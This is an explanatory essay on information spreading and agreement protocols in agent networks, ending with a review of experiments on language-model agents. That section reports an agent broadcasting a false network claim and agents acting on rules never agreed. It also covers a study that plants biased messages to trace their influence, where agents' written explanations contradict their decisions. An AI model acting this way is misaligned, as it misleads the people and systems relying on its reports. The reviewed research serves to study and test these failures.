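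However, agreeing on a value is different from spreading an update. If the hub discovers that the bridge is down while the middle agent still believes it is sound, all the agents may adopt the middle agent's mistaken belief at time 4.

Castañeda and colleagues show that their algorithm's running time is the best possible in networks where every agent's position is equivalent, such as rings and complete networks, if agents decide using only the starting values they have seen. On a ring where at most one agent can crash, this time is $n-1$ rounds, while the general minimum of $f+1$ is only two.

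### How many paths expose a lying relay

A lying relay can do more damage than a crashed one, because it can replace an update with a false one. If A's message reaches D along only one path, through a relay, D cannot check whether the relay changed it. If the message also travels along a second path that shares no relays with the first, D can tell from a mismatch that a relay lied, but not on which path. With three separate paths and at most one liar, D can accept the version that most of them deliver.

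With $f$ liars, sending a report along $f+1$ separate paths guarantees that at least one copy is genuine, so conflicting copies show that someone lied. Guaranteeing that most copies are genuine requires $2f+1$ separate paths.

If the source may also lie, the number of agents matters too. Suppose A tells B that the bridge is down and tells C that it is sound. When B reports what it heard, C can't tell whether A or B is lying. Castañeda and colleagues cite the general requirement for agreement, which is at least $3f+1$ agents in a $(2f+1)$-connected network. For crashes, an $(f+1)$-connected network is enough.

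Digital signatures prevent relays from altering a message unnoticed. An honest source's update then needs only one genuine copy to get through, so $f+1$ separate paths are enough when at most $f$ agents are faulty. Signatures also expose contradictions. If A tells B that the bridge is down but tells C otherwise, B can show C the signed message to prove that A contradicted itself. A signature doesn't show that a message is true, however, and Castañeda and colleagues note that the worst-case minimum of $f+1$ rounds still holds with signatures.

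### Spreading the name of a cheat

Benso (2025), in *A Folk Theorem for Indefinitely Repeated Network Games*, studies players who can see only their neighbours' moves and send messages only to them. If a player breaks an agreement, its neighbours have to let everyone else know who did it, so that the group can punish that player. Players may also lie, for example by accusing an innocent player. Benso shows that the news spreads correctly despite such lies if and only if the network is 2-connected, assuming that only one player departs from the agreed strategy at a time.

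A majority vote would need three separate paths to deal with one liar. Benso's protocol needs only two because players can identify particular messages as false. Each message comes with a random number, called an authentication key. A player can catch a neighbour's lie in two ways:

- The player knows the truth, knows that the neighbour knows it too, and receives a different story.
- The neighbour reports an event too soon for the news to have travelled the distance from where it happened.

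The player then broadcasts the liar's name, the period in which it lied and the key that came with the false message. A player who never received that message could only guess the key.

This reliability takes a long time. If the longest cycle in the network has $n'$ players, the protocol runs for $n'-3$ blocks of $2n'-3$ periods each. On a ring of six players, which has a diameter of 3, it takes 27 periods. It takes just as long if all six are linked to each other, because the longest cycle still has six players. On a ring of 100, which has a diameter of 50, it takes 19,109 periods. The messages state when the cheating happened, so every player who hears of it can work out when the protocol ends.

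### Correcting a faulty call

False reports can also come from honest agents if a call garbles what they say. In *Self-Correcting Gossip Protocols*, Cignarale, van Ditmarsch and colleagues (2026) analyse agents who call each other in pairs and exchange all the values they have collected. Any agent can call any other, and they share a clock. At most one call in a run can go wrong, by flipping one value between 0 and 1, and the agents know this.

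Suppose A's value is 1, but B hears 0 in a faulty call and believes it. When A calls again and B hears 1, B has two conflicting values and can't tell which call was faulty. If B hears 1 again in a third call, it can work out that the 0 was wrong, since otherwise two calls would have been faulty. B then discards the 0 and refuses to accept it from anyone else later, without a central authority having to step in.

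Copies of a value that come from the same call are not independent, just as paths that share a relay are not. If B had passed the false value to C and D before correcting it, another agent could hear 0 from both of them because of a single faulty call.

Even without errors, agents need far more calls to know that everyone has all the values than to spread the values to everyone. Cignarale and colleagues cite minimums of $n-2+\binom n2$ calls for this knowledge and $2n-4$ for spreading the values. For 10 agents, these are 53 and 16 calls, and for 100 agents, 5,048 and 196. Both minimums rise if a call might be faulty. Agents that exchange only their values can't reach any higher level of knowledge, however many calls they make.

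## When agents exchange opinions instead of evidence

An agent with evidence that the bridge is down can forward that evidence, as in flooding, or send only its conclusion, such as a 75% probability that the bridge is down. An opinion is often much shorter than the evidence behind it, but the recipient has to infer what the sender saw. The diameter is still a lower limit on the time, because information needs that long to travel between the two agents farthest apart. The actual time can be far longer, and it depends on how closely the agents need to agree, how many there are, and where the network has loops or bottlenecks.

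### Aumann's theorem

Suppose two agents have the same prior, meaning they assigned the same probabilities before either saw any evidence. Aumann proved that if their current probabilities for a fact $\varphi$ are common knowledge, those probabilities are equal, even if the agents have seen different evidence.

The proof is short. Let $P$ be the set of states that chains of indistinguishable states can reach from the actual one. Agent 1's information divides $P$ into cells $P_1, P_2, \ldots$ Its probability for $\varphi$ is common knowledge, so it must be the same number, $q_1$, in every cell:

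$$p(\varphi\cap P_j)=q_1\,p(P_j)\quad\text{for every } j.$$

Adding these equations gives $p(\varphi\cap P)=q_1\,p(P)$, so $q_1$ is the probability of $\varphi$ given $P$. The same calculation for agent 2 gives the same number.

Knowing each other's probabilities isn't enough to make the agents agree. Aumann's four states show this when they are equally likely and $\varphi$ is "the state is α or δ". In α, agent 1 can't rule out β, so it gives $\varphi$ probability 1/2. Agent 2 can't rule out β or γ, so it gives $\varphi$ probability 1/3. Each can work out the other's probability.

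The agents stop disagreeing once they say their numbers aloud. When agent 2 says 1/3, agent 1 learns nothing about the state, but it becomes common knowledge that the state isn't δ. Agent 1 then says 1/2. Agent 1 would now have said 0 in γ, so agent 2 rules out γ and also moves to 1/2. As with the muddy children, the agents make progress by announcing things they both already knew.

*People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* (2015) points out that, although the theorem's wording doesn't suggest it, the proof also requires common knowledge that the agents share this particular prior and that each agent updates it by discarding the states its evidence rules out.

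### Four identical answers, then a different one

In *We Can't Disagree Forever*, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982) proved that two agents with a common prior will agree after finitely many steps if they take turns announcing their probabilities for an event. The process ends because there are only finitely many states to rule out. Once further announcements rule out no more states, both probabilities are common knowledge and, by Aumann's theorem, equal.

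Progress may not be visible in the numbers along the way. *Rational Dialogues* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 2023) gives an example, shown here with the weights multiplied by 12 to make them whole numbers. There are 176 equally likely cases, and $\varphi$ is true in some of them. Agent A learns which row the actual case is in, and B learns the column.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 |
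|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 9 true, 3 false | – | 24 false | – | – |
| Row 2 | – | 3 true | 9 false | – | – |
| Row 3 | 24 false | 8 true | – | – | – |
| Row 4 | – | – | 12 true | – | 36 false |
| Row 5 | – | 33 false | 3 false | 12 true | – |

The actual case is in row 1 and column 1. A starts.

| Announcement | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| A: 1/4 | Nothing, because every row gives 1/4 |
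| B: 1/4 | Columns 4 and 5, which would have given 1 and 0 |
| A: 1/4 | Rows 4 and 5, which would now have given 1 and 0 |
| B: 1/4 | Columns 2 and 3, which would now have given 1 and 0 |
| A: 3/4 | Row 3, which would now have given 0 |
| B: 3/4 | Nothing |

If the agents had stopped as soon as their numbers matched, they would have settled on 1/4. If they had told each other the row and column instead, each would have reached 3/4 after one message from the other.

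Someone who sees only the announcements can't tell how close the exchange is to ending. In *Rational Dialogues*, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis prove that two rational agents could produce any finite sequence of announcements, provided that once one claims certainty, the other agrees at once. The two can also repeat the same conflicting numbers for any number of steps before they suddenly agree.

The probability the agents settle on may also be worse than the one they would have reached by sharing evidence. Suppose A sees one fair coin, B sees another, and both want to know whether the coins match. Each gives a probability of 1/2 whatever it sees, so they agree immediately and learn nothing, although telling each other what they saw would give them the answer.

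Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis show that such cases are rare, because they depend on exact coincidences in the prior. If B's coin lands heads 51% of the time, A says 51% after seeing heads and 49% after seeing tails, so B can infer what A saw. This works only if A reports the exact number, because if A rounds to the nearest 5%, it says 50% both times.

### Private reports in a larger group

Agents in a network don't hear every announcement. In *Communication, consensus, and knowledge*, Parikh and Krasucki (1990) studied agents who report privately along the links of a strongly connected network and use every link again and again. They proved that all the agents' reports eventually become equal if the rule that turns information into reports is convex. A rule is convex if the report for the union of two disjoint sets of possibilities is always a weighted average of the reports for each set,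 with both weights positive. Probabilities and expected values satisfy this condition.

To see why the condition is enough, suppose the agents no longer learn anything from the reports. Let $x$ be the highest number that any agent would report in any state, and let A be an agent that would report it.

1. An agent B that listens to A can already tell when A reports $x$.
2. Across the states in which A reports $x$, B's reports average $x$. None of them is higher, so B reports $x$ in all of these states.
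3. The same is true of agents that listen to B, and so on. The network is strongly connected, so this eventually leads back to A. All agents therefore report $x$ in exactly the same states.
4. We can set those states aside and repeat the argument with the next highest number.

Without convexity, the agents may never agree. Suppose A sends to B, B sends to C and C sends to A. Each holds a digit from 1 to 3 and also knows the digit of the agent it listens to. They all follow the same rule: anyone who knows A's and C's digits reports A's, anyone who knows A's and B's reports B's, and anyone who knows B's and C's reports C's. Each agent then sends its own digit to the one other agent that already knows it, so nobody learns anything. If the digits are 1, 2 and 3, the reports stay 1, 2 and 3 forever.

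This rule can satisfy a weaker condition, that merging two separate sets with the same report leaves the report unchanged. That condition is enough for two agents who hear each other, but not for three in a ring. The rule isn't convex, because an agent that knew only that A's digit was 1 would have to report 1. Splitting that case by B's digit gives reports of 1, 2 and 3, whose average is higher than 1.

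C never learns A's digit here, so the reports don't become common knowledge either. *Efficient communication, common knowledge, and consensus* proves that private reporting can fail in this way, contrary to earlier claims. Its remedy is for agents to pass on the latest report they know of from everyone else along with their own.

Agents who report probabilities do better if they all know who reports to whom and when. By the end of the process, all agents report the same probability in each state, so each agent can infer the others' probabilities from its own, and the agreement is common knowledge. But the probabilities may match long before the process ends, as they did in the table, and that temporary agreement is not common knowledge.

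If messages can get lost, as in the coordinated attack problem, agents may agree permanently without their agreement being common knowledge. Tsakas and Voorneveld (2011) show in *On consensus through communication without a commonly known protocol* that agents may not even agree if they have slightly different information about who reports to whom.

### Aaronson's bound

Most research on Bayesian agents in networks asks whether they agree exactly in the end, according to *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (2024). Aaronson (2005), in *The Complexity of Agreement*, counts the messages they need for approximate agreement. The agents want their estimates of some quantity between 0 and 1 to differ by at most $\varepsilon$, with probability at least $1-\delta$ under their common prior. Two agents who take turns announcing their estimates need at most

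$$\frac{1}{\delta\varepsilon^2}$$

messages. To agree within 0.1 with 90% probability, they need at most 1,000. The bound doesn't depend on how much evidence they hold, and messages of two bits each are enough if we allow a larger constant factor.

The proof tracks the average squares of the estimates. If $X$ is A's estimate when it reports to B, and $Y$ is B's estimate afterwards, then

$$\mathbb E[Y^2]=\mathbb E[X^2]+\mathbb E[(Y-X)^2].$$

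This holds because $Y$ averages $X$ over all the states in which A would report $X$. When the agents differ by more than $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $\delta$, the last term is more than $\delta\varepsilon^2$. The average square can't exceed 1, so the agents can differ this much at most $1/(\delta\varepsilon^2)$ times.

For $N$ agents in a strongly connected network of diameter $D$, Aaronson sends the reports out from one agent along a spanning tree, back to it along another, and so on repeatedly. Every pair then agrees to the same standard after

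$$O\!\left(\frac{ND^2}{\delta\varepsilon^2}\right)$$

messages. The diameter enters because two agents who differ by $\varepsilon$ may be up to $2D$ links apart along the trees. Some pair of neighbours between them must then differ by at least $\varepsilon/2D$, and progress depends on the square of that difference.

In the six-agent network, $N=6$ and $D=5$. With $\varepsilon=\delta=0.1$, the expression comes to 150,000 messages, ignoring constant factors. If all six agents flooded their evidence instead, they would need 42 messages, and every agent would have all the evidence by time 5.

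Aaronson counts messages sent one at a time. Messages at the same level of a tree can travel in the same round, so one trip out and back takes at most $2D$ rounds. The proof requires on the order of $D^2/(\delta\varepsilon^2)$ such trips, so the total is on the order of $D^3/(\delta\varepsilon^2)$ rounds, regardless of the number of agents.

These are upper limits, and agents may finish much sooner. But Aaronson constructs cases in which two agents who keep announcing their estimates need almost $1/\varepsilon^2$ messages. Each agent holds a long string of hidden values, and each announcement reveals one value, which makes the other agent's next value relevant. A different protocol needs only two short messages in these cases.

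A group with a deadline also has no single stopping time that works for every problem. For any number of messages, there may be a problem in which the agents nearly agree up to that point and then suddenly disagree.

The calculations can also be enormous. Aaronson shows how agents with limited computing power can imitate ideal ones. The number of steps this takes doesn't depend on the amount of evidence, but it is exponential in $1/(\delta^3\varepsilon^6)$, which is a billion when $\varepsilon=\delta=0.1$.

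Agents can also announce the action they think is best instead of a probability. *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (2026) shows that this exchange can take arbitrarily many bits, even in problems that a better protocol could solve with few.

None of these bounds concerns accuracy. Two agents can agree without sending any messages if both ignore their evidence and answer 1/2. Agents who copy the majority, as language models sometimes do, can agree on a wrong answer.

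### Many tasks and no common prior

Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, extends Aaronson's setting to groups of people and AI systems that must agree about several tasks and may start with different priors. For $M$ tasks and $N$ agents, they need at most

$$O\!\left(MN^2S+\frac{M^3N^7}{\varepsilon^2\delta^2}\right)$$

messages, where $S$ is the number of possible states of the largest task. (Nayebi writes $D$ for this number, but it has nothing to do with the diameter.)

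Aaronson's bound has no term like $MN^2S$, which can be very large. If a task's state consists of the answers to 20 yes-or-no questions, $S$ is about a million, and each further question doubles it. The other term is only on the order of 10,000 for two agents, one task and $\varepsilon=\delta=0.1$, but doubling the number of agents multiplies it by 128.

Nayebi also proves lower bounds showing that no protocol can make agreement fast when the number of tasks or agents is exponentially large. The upper bounds for agents with limited computing power and noisy messages are even worse, because they are exponential in the size of the task space, the number of tasks and the number of agents.

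### Combining measurements

Agents can agree much faster when their evidence has a simple form. In *Efficient Bayesian Learning in Social Networks with Gaussian Estimators*, Mossel, Olsman and Tamuz (2010) study $N$ agents who each measure the same quantity once, with independent, normally distributed errors of equal variance. In each round, every agent tells its neighbours its best estimate, then updates that estimate using everything it has heard so far. Links are two-way, and the agents know the whole network.

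All the agents end up with the plain average of the measurements, which is the best estimate they could make from all the evidence. On any connected network, this takes at most

$$2N\cdot D$$

rounds. Whenever an agent's estimate changes, the agent has learned a new independent combination of the measurements, and there are only $N$ of these to learn. If an agent's estimate stays the same for $2D$ rounds, its neighbours must have had the same estimate for nearly as long, their neighbours for slightly less, and so on across the whole network, so everyone has finished.

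On a tree, $D$ rounds are enough. Suppose robots A, B and C stand in a line, with two-way links between neighbours, and measure a river's depth as 2, 5 and 11 metres. After one round, A's estimate is 3.5, B's is 6 and C's is 8. A and C know that B has combined all three measurements, so in the second round they copy its 6.

In larger trees, agents also have to subtract what they have already counted. They can do this because news from each branch reaches them through only one neighbour. A balanced binary tree of 1,023 agents has diameter 18, so they finish in 18 rounds, while the general bound is 36,828.

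Loops make this harder, because the same measurement can arrive mixed into several neighbours' estimates. Highly symmetric networks still take only $D$ rounds. A hypercube of 1,024 agents with ten links each, for example, has a diameter of 10 and takes 10 rounds. But in simulations by Mossel and colleagues, two or three random swaps of links usually made such networks as slow as random ones, which took about $N$ rounds divided by the number of links per agent. For the hypercube, that is about 100 rounds, although a few swaps hardly change the diameter. Mossel and colleagues conjecture that on the order of $N$ rounds are enough for any network.

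### Repeated averaging

Many systems use a simpler method, in which each agent repeatedly replaces its estimate with an average of its own and its neighbours'. The agents don't need a map or a memory of earlier rounds. For the three robots, this is how it compares with the Bayesian method:

| Time | Bayesian estimates (A, B, C) | Repeated averaging (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2, 5, 11 | 2, 5, 11 |
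| 1 | 3.5, 6, 8 | 3.5, 6, 8 |
| 2 | 6, 6, 6 | 4.75, 5.83, 7 |
| 3 | 6, 6, 6 | 5.29, 5.86, 6.42 |
| In the limit | 6, 6, 6 | 5.86, 5.86, 5.86 |

Averaging never quite finishes, and it approaches the wrong number because B has more neighbours, which gives its estimate more weight. The robots can approach the correct number, 6, by giving each neighbour's estimate a weight of 1/3 and their own the remainder, but the gap between A and C then shrinks by only a third each round instead of a half.

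The speed depends on the eigenvalues of the matrix of weights. The largest eigenvalue is 1, and if $\lambda$ is the next largest in absolute value, the slowest-fading part of the disagreement is multiplied by $|\lambda|$ each round. For the robots in the table, $\lambda=1/2$. The next table shows how long this part takes to shrink to 1% of its original size if agents give equal weight to themselves and each neighbour.

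| Network, with two-way links | Diameter | Rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Line of 3 agents | 2 | 7 |
| Ring of 100 | 50 | about 3,500 |
| Ring of 200 | 100 | about 14,000 |
| Two complete graphs of 500, joined by one link | 3 | about 580,000 |

Doubling the size of the ring doubles its diameter but quadruples the time. In the last network, only one agent on each side hears anything from the other side, and it gives what it hears a weight of 1/501.

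Agents can reach the exact average, and much sooner, if a designer chooses different weights for each round. The three robots need only two rounds. In round 1, B averages all three measurements, and in round 2, A and C copy the result. Hendrickx, Jungers and colleagues (2012), in *Graph diameter, eigenvalues, and minimum-time consensus*, examine the conjecture that $D$ rounds are always enough for such a scheme. The conjecture is true for trees and for many symmetric networks.

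They disprove it in general with a network of ten agents and diameter 2. For several pairs of agents, only one two-link route connects the sender to the receiver, so that route has to carry the sender's full share of the average. These requirements fix the weights on two other routes, both from agent 2 to agent 7. Each also carries a full share, so agent 7 counts agent 2's measurement twice.

However, on a connected network with two-way links, twice the radius is always enough rounds. The agents send partial sums along a tree to an agent at the centre, which then sends back the average. Someone who can choose the weights can therefore avoid the delays in the table. Even the two complete graphs need only four rounds.

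### When to send evidence

For an update such as "the bridge is down", the agents should send the evidence. A timestamped report is short, reaches everyone within $D$ rounds, and can become common knowledge in that time. An opinion is hardly any shorter and gives the recipient less information.

An opinion also doesn't show how much evidence is behind it. In an example from Aumann, two people toss the same coin separately, and at first consider every possible bias equally likely. Someone who has seen three heads and one tail gives the next toss a 2/3 chance of landing heads, and so does someone who has seen a single head. If the other person has seen one tail, the probability given both people's tosses is 4/7 in the first case and 1/2 in the second. They could work this out by exchanging more opinions, but reporting "three heads, one tail" would settle it in one message.

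Inferring evidence from opinions is also fragile. *Probability Space & Aumann Agreement*, a forum post, points out that each agent must know exactly what the other could have seen, and that a single mistake can ruin every later step. A LessWrong review of *We Can't Disagree Forever* adds that people who imitate the process are likely to get stuck, so the key to agreement is sharing their actual observations and analysis.

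Opinions make more sense when the evidence is too long to send, since Aaronson's bound doesn't depend on the evidence's length. They also make more sense when the evidence is private. For example, if four agents form a star and combine their measurements by Mossel and colleagues' method, each outer agent learns the overall average and the hub's measurement, but only the sum of the other two measurements. An opinion is also enough if the sender has already seen everything the recipient has, because the recipient can then adopt it, as A and C did with B's estimate of the river's depth.

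Often the best message is a short summary of the evidence, such as a count of heads and tails or a measurement with its margin of error. If each summary names the agent it came from, no agent counts it twice. Agents who share a prior and flood these summaries can all calculate the same opinion by round $D$, so they also have a definite round in which to act on it.

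## Tests with language-model agents

A language model is a program that writes text in response to text. Developers build agents around such models and connect these agents so they can divide work and check each other's answers. In each round, the model reads the messages its agent has received and writes new ones, with no fixed rule for what it passes on.

Flooding delivers an update to every agent by round $D$, the network's diameter, if every agent forwards what it receives, alters nothing and keeps what it has heard. Common knowledge also requires a rule that all the agents follow and can take for granted. A language model can break each of these assumptions. It may leave out an update that seems unimportant, distort it in a paraphrase, or overlook it later in a long conversation. Its output is also partly random, so even agents that know its instructions can't predict exactly what it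 will send.

The lower limit still holds, because it applies to every protocol. Experiments are needed to find out whether language models also keep to the upper limit. The simulations by Alshammari and Bennis and those in *Preregistered Belief Revision Contracts* don't test this, because their agents followed fixed rules. Most experiments with language models record only whether the agents agree at the end.

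### Five problems for a network of agents

Grötschla, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *AGENTSNET*, gave networks of language-model agents five classic problems from distributed computing:

- **Consensus:** all agents choose the same value, 0 or 1.
- **Leader election:** exactly one agent says that it is the leader.
- **Matching:** neighbours form pairs until no two unpaired agents are neighbours.
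- **Colouring:** each agent joins a group that none of its neighbours is in.
- **Vertex cover:** the agents choose coordinators so that every link has one at either end, with none to spare.

The main test used 27 networks of 4, 8 or 16 agents with two-way links. Nine were small-world networks, nine were scale-free networks, in which a few hubs have many links, and nine were Delaunay networks, which link agents to others nearby on a plane. All agents in a network ran the same model. Each received its own name, its neighbours' names, the number of agents and the number of rounds, but no map of the network and no forwarding rule, so the agents had to invent a protocol while using it.

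Agents had four to six rounds for matching, colouring and vertex cover, depending on the size of the network. Consensus and leader election may require information from the whole network, so Grötschla and colleagues allowed $2D+1$ rounds for these tasks so that every pair of agents could exchange messages at least once. In the worst case, a message and its confirmation take $2D$ rounds, one fewer than the limit.

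An ordinary program could do both tasks in $D$ rounds. Every agent would flood its name and its list of neighbours, and the agent whose name comes first alphabetically would be the leader. If the agents could take it for granted that they all ran this program, the result would also be common knowledge by round $D$. Language models that fail at these tasks therefore had enough rounds to succeed.

The next table gives the percentage of problems that each model solved. A group succeeded only if all its agents' answers fitted together.

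| Model | Consensus | Leader election | Matching | Colouring | Vertex cover | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99 | 89 | 75 | 62 | 73 | 80 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100 | 96 | 55 | 58 | 40 | 70 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100 | 100 | 55 | 39 | 50 | 69 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Thinking | 99 | 98 | 47 | 53 | 43 | 68 |
| o4-mini | 92 | 92 | 33 | 22 | 27 | 53 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 85 | 69 | 36 | 32 | 16 | 48 |
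| GPT-4.1 mini | 99 | 86 | 12 | 5 | 22 | 45 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 85 | 56 | 20 | 20 | 7 | 38 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 67 | 38 | 30 | 21 | 13 | 34 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 69 | 19 | 18 | 14 | 8 | 26 |

All ten models were available by May 2025, so the scores don't show what current models can do.

The high consensus scores are also weak evidence that information spread across the networks. The agents had no starting values, and any shared answer counted, so copies of a model that always picks 1 would succeed without sending any messages. Leader election is a better test because identical answers always fail, but $n$ agents that each said yes with probability $1/n$ would still succeed about 40% of the time without communicating. Llama 4 Scout did no better than this baseline, and Claude 3.5 Haiku did much worse.

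Scores generally fell as networks grew. Grötschla and colleagues tested Gemini 2.0 Flash on 81 more networks of 20 to 100 agents, with $2D+1$ rounds for every task. With 100 agents, the model solved almost none of the tasks.

The strict scoring accounts for some of this decline. If each of 100 agents independently has a 3% chance of giving a wrong answer, all of them are right only 5% of the time. Networks that failed often came close to a solution. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 58% of the colouring problems, but 96% of links joined agents with different colours, as a correct colouring requires of every link.

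### What went wrong in the conversations

The transcripts show failures that have little to do with distance. In one run with o4-mini, four agents were all linked to each other and had to find a vertex cover, which requires three coordinators. Three of them had worked this out, but in the last round the fourth, Jeremy, told them that the network was a star with Jeremy at the centre and that Jeremy alone should coordinate. Two believed this. The third, Danielle, noticed that it contradicted earlier messages and kept to the old plan, in which Danielle was not a coordinator. As a result, only Jeremy coordinated, which left three links uncovered.

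Jeremy's message reached everyone in one round, as the diameter allows. But it was false, and the agents that received it drew different conclusions.

In a matching problem with eight agents, Kyle and Dorothy each told the other in round 2 that they were pairing up with someone else. Both plans fell through, but neither told the other, so both ended up alone although they were neighbours. Grötschla and colleagues found that agents generally accept what their neighbours tell them, even when it is out of date.

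Agents also relied on rules that the group had never adopted. In a colouring problem, an agent named Henry sent "PRIORITY: 42" to its neighbours and asked for their numbers. Another agent, Kyle, correctly guessed that the numbers would decide who chose a group first. By the last round, Henry was reasoning from an "agreed greedy rule" as if it were common knowledge, though it wasn't even mutual knowledge. Other agents were following their own assumptions, and three of them switched groups after announcing their choice.

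In another run, agents saw that too many had picked Group 2, and several moved to Group 3 in the same round. They had no rule for deciding who should move.

Some agents did more than the task required. Kayla noticed that Bobby and Brandon, who were neighbours, had both chosen Group 4, and warned them without being asked.

### Does the network or the model set the limit?

In *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance*, Orogat, Rostam and Mansour (2026) reused the five tasks with 4 to 100 agents. They kept the model fixed, varied the network, and again set the limit for the global tasks at $2D+1$ rounds. Only complete networks reached consensus consistently, and they took three rounds at every size. Small-world and scale-free networks failed at leader election at every size.

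Orogat and colleagues conclude that the network governs coordination, and that in sparse networks the agents form clusters that can't merge in the rounds available. The round limit counts against this explanation, because $2D+1$ rounds are enough for news to cross any connected network and come back. Gemini 2.5 Flash had also solved every consensus and leader-election problem on the same three kinds of network, with up to 16 agents. So agents can agree on those networks, at least at that size, and whether they do depends on the model. Orogat and colleagues also ran each configuration only once.

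Complete networks probably help because each agent reads every other agent's messages directly. No agent has to relay an update, so a relay that omits or distorts one can do much less damage.

Orogat and colleagues also tested whether agents can replace an outdated fact in memory. None of the software frameworks they studied has a built-in way to revise or delete a stored fact. After updates that contradicted earlier information, the best setup answered 36% of single-step questions correctly, and every setup scored below 5% on questions that required several steps. An agent could therefore be told that the bridge is down and later retrieve the old report that it is sound.

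### Agreeing on a letter

Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026), in *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, studied agreement among agents that had no news to spread. Sixteen agents running Gemini 2.0 Flash played a naming game. In each round, two randomly chosen neighbours each picked one of ten letters without seeing the other's choice. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent remembered only its last 2, 5 or 10 meetings.

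Every agent had three neighbours. Four of the eight networks had short paths and little clustering, while the other four were more clustered or centralised and had longer paths. Each combination of network and memory length had 18 runs, for a total of 432 runs of 1,600 rounds each. A run counted as settled once the number of letters in use stayed close to its final level.

| Network | Memory | Rounds to settle | Matching choices in the last 50 rounds |
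|---|---|---|---|
| Short paths | 2 | 419 | 99.6% |
| Short paths | 10 | 615 | 85.2% |
| Clustered | 2 | 926 | 94.2% |
| Clustered | 10 | 190 | 89.1% |

The fastest groups settled quickly because they stopped before reaching full agreement. Each cluster agreed on its own letter, and after that only meetings between agents from different clusters ended in a mismatch. At every memory length, clustered networks ended with more letters in use than the other networks.

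More memory reduced the number of matches in both kinds of network, although in the theory it can never hurt, because an agent can ignore what it doesn't need. An agent that remembers only its last two meetings could not reliably keep an update, but it quickly stops using letters that others have abandoned.

In all eight networks, agents that bridged different parts of the network matched their partners less often than other agents. Updates have to pass through these agents to cross the network. These agents also receive the most conflicting evidence about which letter to use.

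### Agreeing on a verdict

In Han, Tan and colleagues (2026), *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, seven agents judged 448 claims that professional fact-checkers had examined. Each agent gave a verdict and a confidence level and saw those of its neighbours. A formula then repeatedly combined the verdicts, giving more weight to confident ones, until all seven agents agreed or ten rounds had passed.

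The next table uses the setting that most often gave the best accuracy. In that setting, the formula weights an agent's own verdict three times as heavily as a neighbour's when both are equally confident.

| Neighbours per agent | Diameter | Rounds to agree, GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 | Accuracy, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (ring) | 3 | 5.8 | 5.1 | 5.6 | 79% |
| 4 | 2 | 4.3 | 4.1 | 4.2 | 83% |
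| 6 (complete) | 1 | 3.8 | 3.4 | 3.2 | 85% |

The diameter is two thirds smaller in the complete network than in the ring, but the time to agree is only 33–43% shorter. In the complete network, every verdict reaches everyone in one round, so the agents spend the remaining rounds settling their differences. The averages may understate the delay, since groups that still disagree after ten rounds have no consensus time to include.

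In most of Han and colleagues' measurements, agents took longer to agree when they gave more weight to their neighbours, although the paper suggests that doing so may help them agree sooner. GPT-4o agents on the ring needed 6.4 rounds when the formula gave no weight to their own verdicts, and 5.0 when it gave no weight to their neighbours'. The agents could still read their neighbours' reports in the second case, so the text must have persuaded them.

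Groups of GPT-4o agents were more accurate than a single agent, which got 70% of the claims right. But when agents had more links and relied less on themselves, groups also confidently settled on more wrong answers. The experiment measures agreement, which the formula partly produces, and doesn't show when any piece of evidence arrived.

### Tracing one planted message

Chataigner, Arzaghi and colleagues (2026), in *Corrupting Ties*, came closer to measuring a message's arrival. They replaced one or more agents' responses with known messages, then compared every later decision with the corresponding decision in a run that had the same random seed but no planted messages.

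Five agents running the same model predicted people's income, reoffending or return to hospital, using 1,000 cases for each task. The planted response was always "true" for men and "false" for women, with a sexist justification. With Qwen3-8B, the model that followed the bias most, the effect depended strongly on where the message entered:

- In a chain, a message planted at the first agent changed about 25% of the second agent's decisions. One planted at the second agent changed 32% of the third's.
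- In a star, a message planted at the centre changed about 27% of the outer agents' decisions. Messages planted at one to three outer agents changed almost none of the centre's, and messages at all four changed about 13.5%.
- In a complete network, and in one where each agent heard from three others, few decisions changed unless four of the five agents had planted responses.

The complete network has the smallest diameter, so the planted message reached everyone soonest, but it had little influence because each agent also heard several genuine opinions. An unchanged decision therefore doesn't show that a message failed to arrive, since the agent may have read it and rejected it.

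Distance also predicted influence poorly when the agents formed a cycle, with the first agent making the final decision. Planting the message at the fifth agent, just before the end, changed 14% of final decisions, while planting it at the fourth changed 28%. Chataigner and colleagues suggest that the first agent could recognise the sexism when it was open, in the original message, but not after the fifth agent had paraphrased it. If so, the paraphrasing made the message more persuasive.

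Other models reacted differently. In chains and cycles, Gemma-4-26B-A4B tended to move away from the planted bias, while Gemma-4-12B changed its decisions in both directions. Some models changed many decisions between runs even when no bias had been planted, so comparing with a single such run could be misleading.

The agents' explanations weren't reliable evidence of influence either. Some of them rejected the sexist argument in writing and reversed their decision anyway.

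### Giving agents common knowledge

None of these experiments tests what agents know about each other's knowledge. Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026), in *ToM4AI 2026*, include a proposal for one that would. In *Who Knows Who Knows?*, Song and colleagues describe a game in which agents explore a grid, work out the colour of a key and must unlock a door at the same moment. They would count a fact as approximate common knowledge when three things happen within a short time:

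- All agents hold the same beliefs about the fact, and about each other's beliefs.
- They acknowledge this to each other, in words such as "I know that you know".
- Nobody changes their mind for at least three turns.

Song and colleagues propose to compare three groups of language-model agents: agents that chat freely, agents prompted to state what they believe, and agents prompted to state what they and others believe. They expect the third group to do best but have not yet reported results.

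The criteria cover only the first two levels of knowledge, and $E^2$ can hold when $E^3$ fails, as with the two newspapers waiting to publish. All messages also go into a transcript that every agent can see, so the agents don't need acknowledgements if they can take for granted that everyone reads it each turn. Because of this shared transcript, the game can't test the effect of distance, although Song and colleagues plan later versions with partial or unreliable communication.

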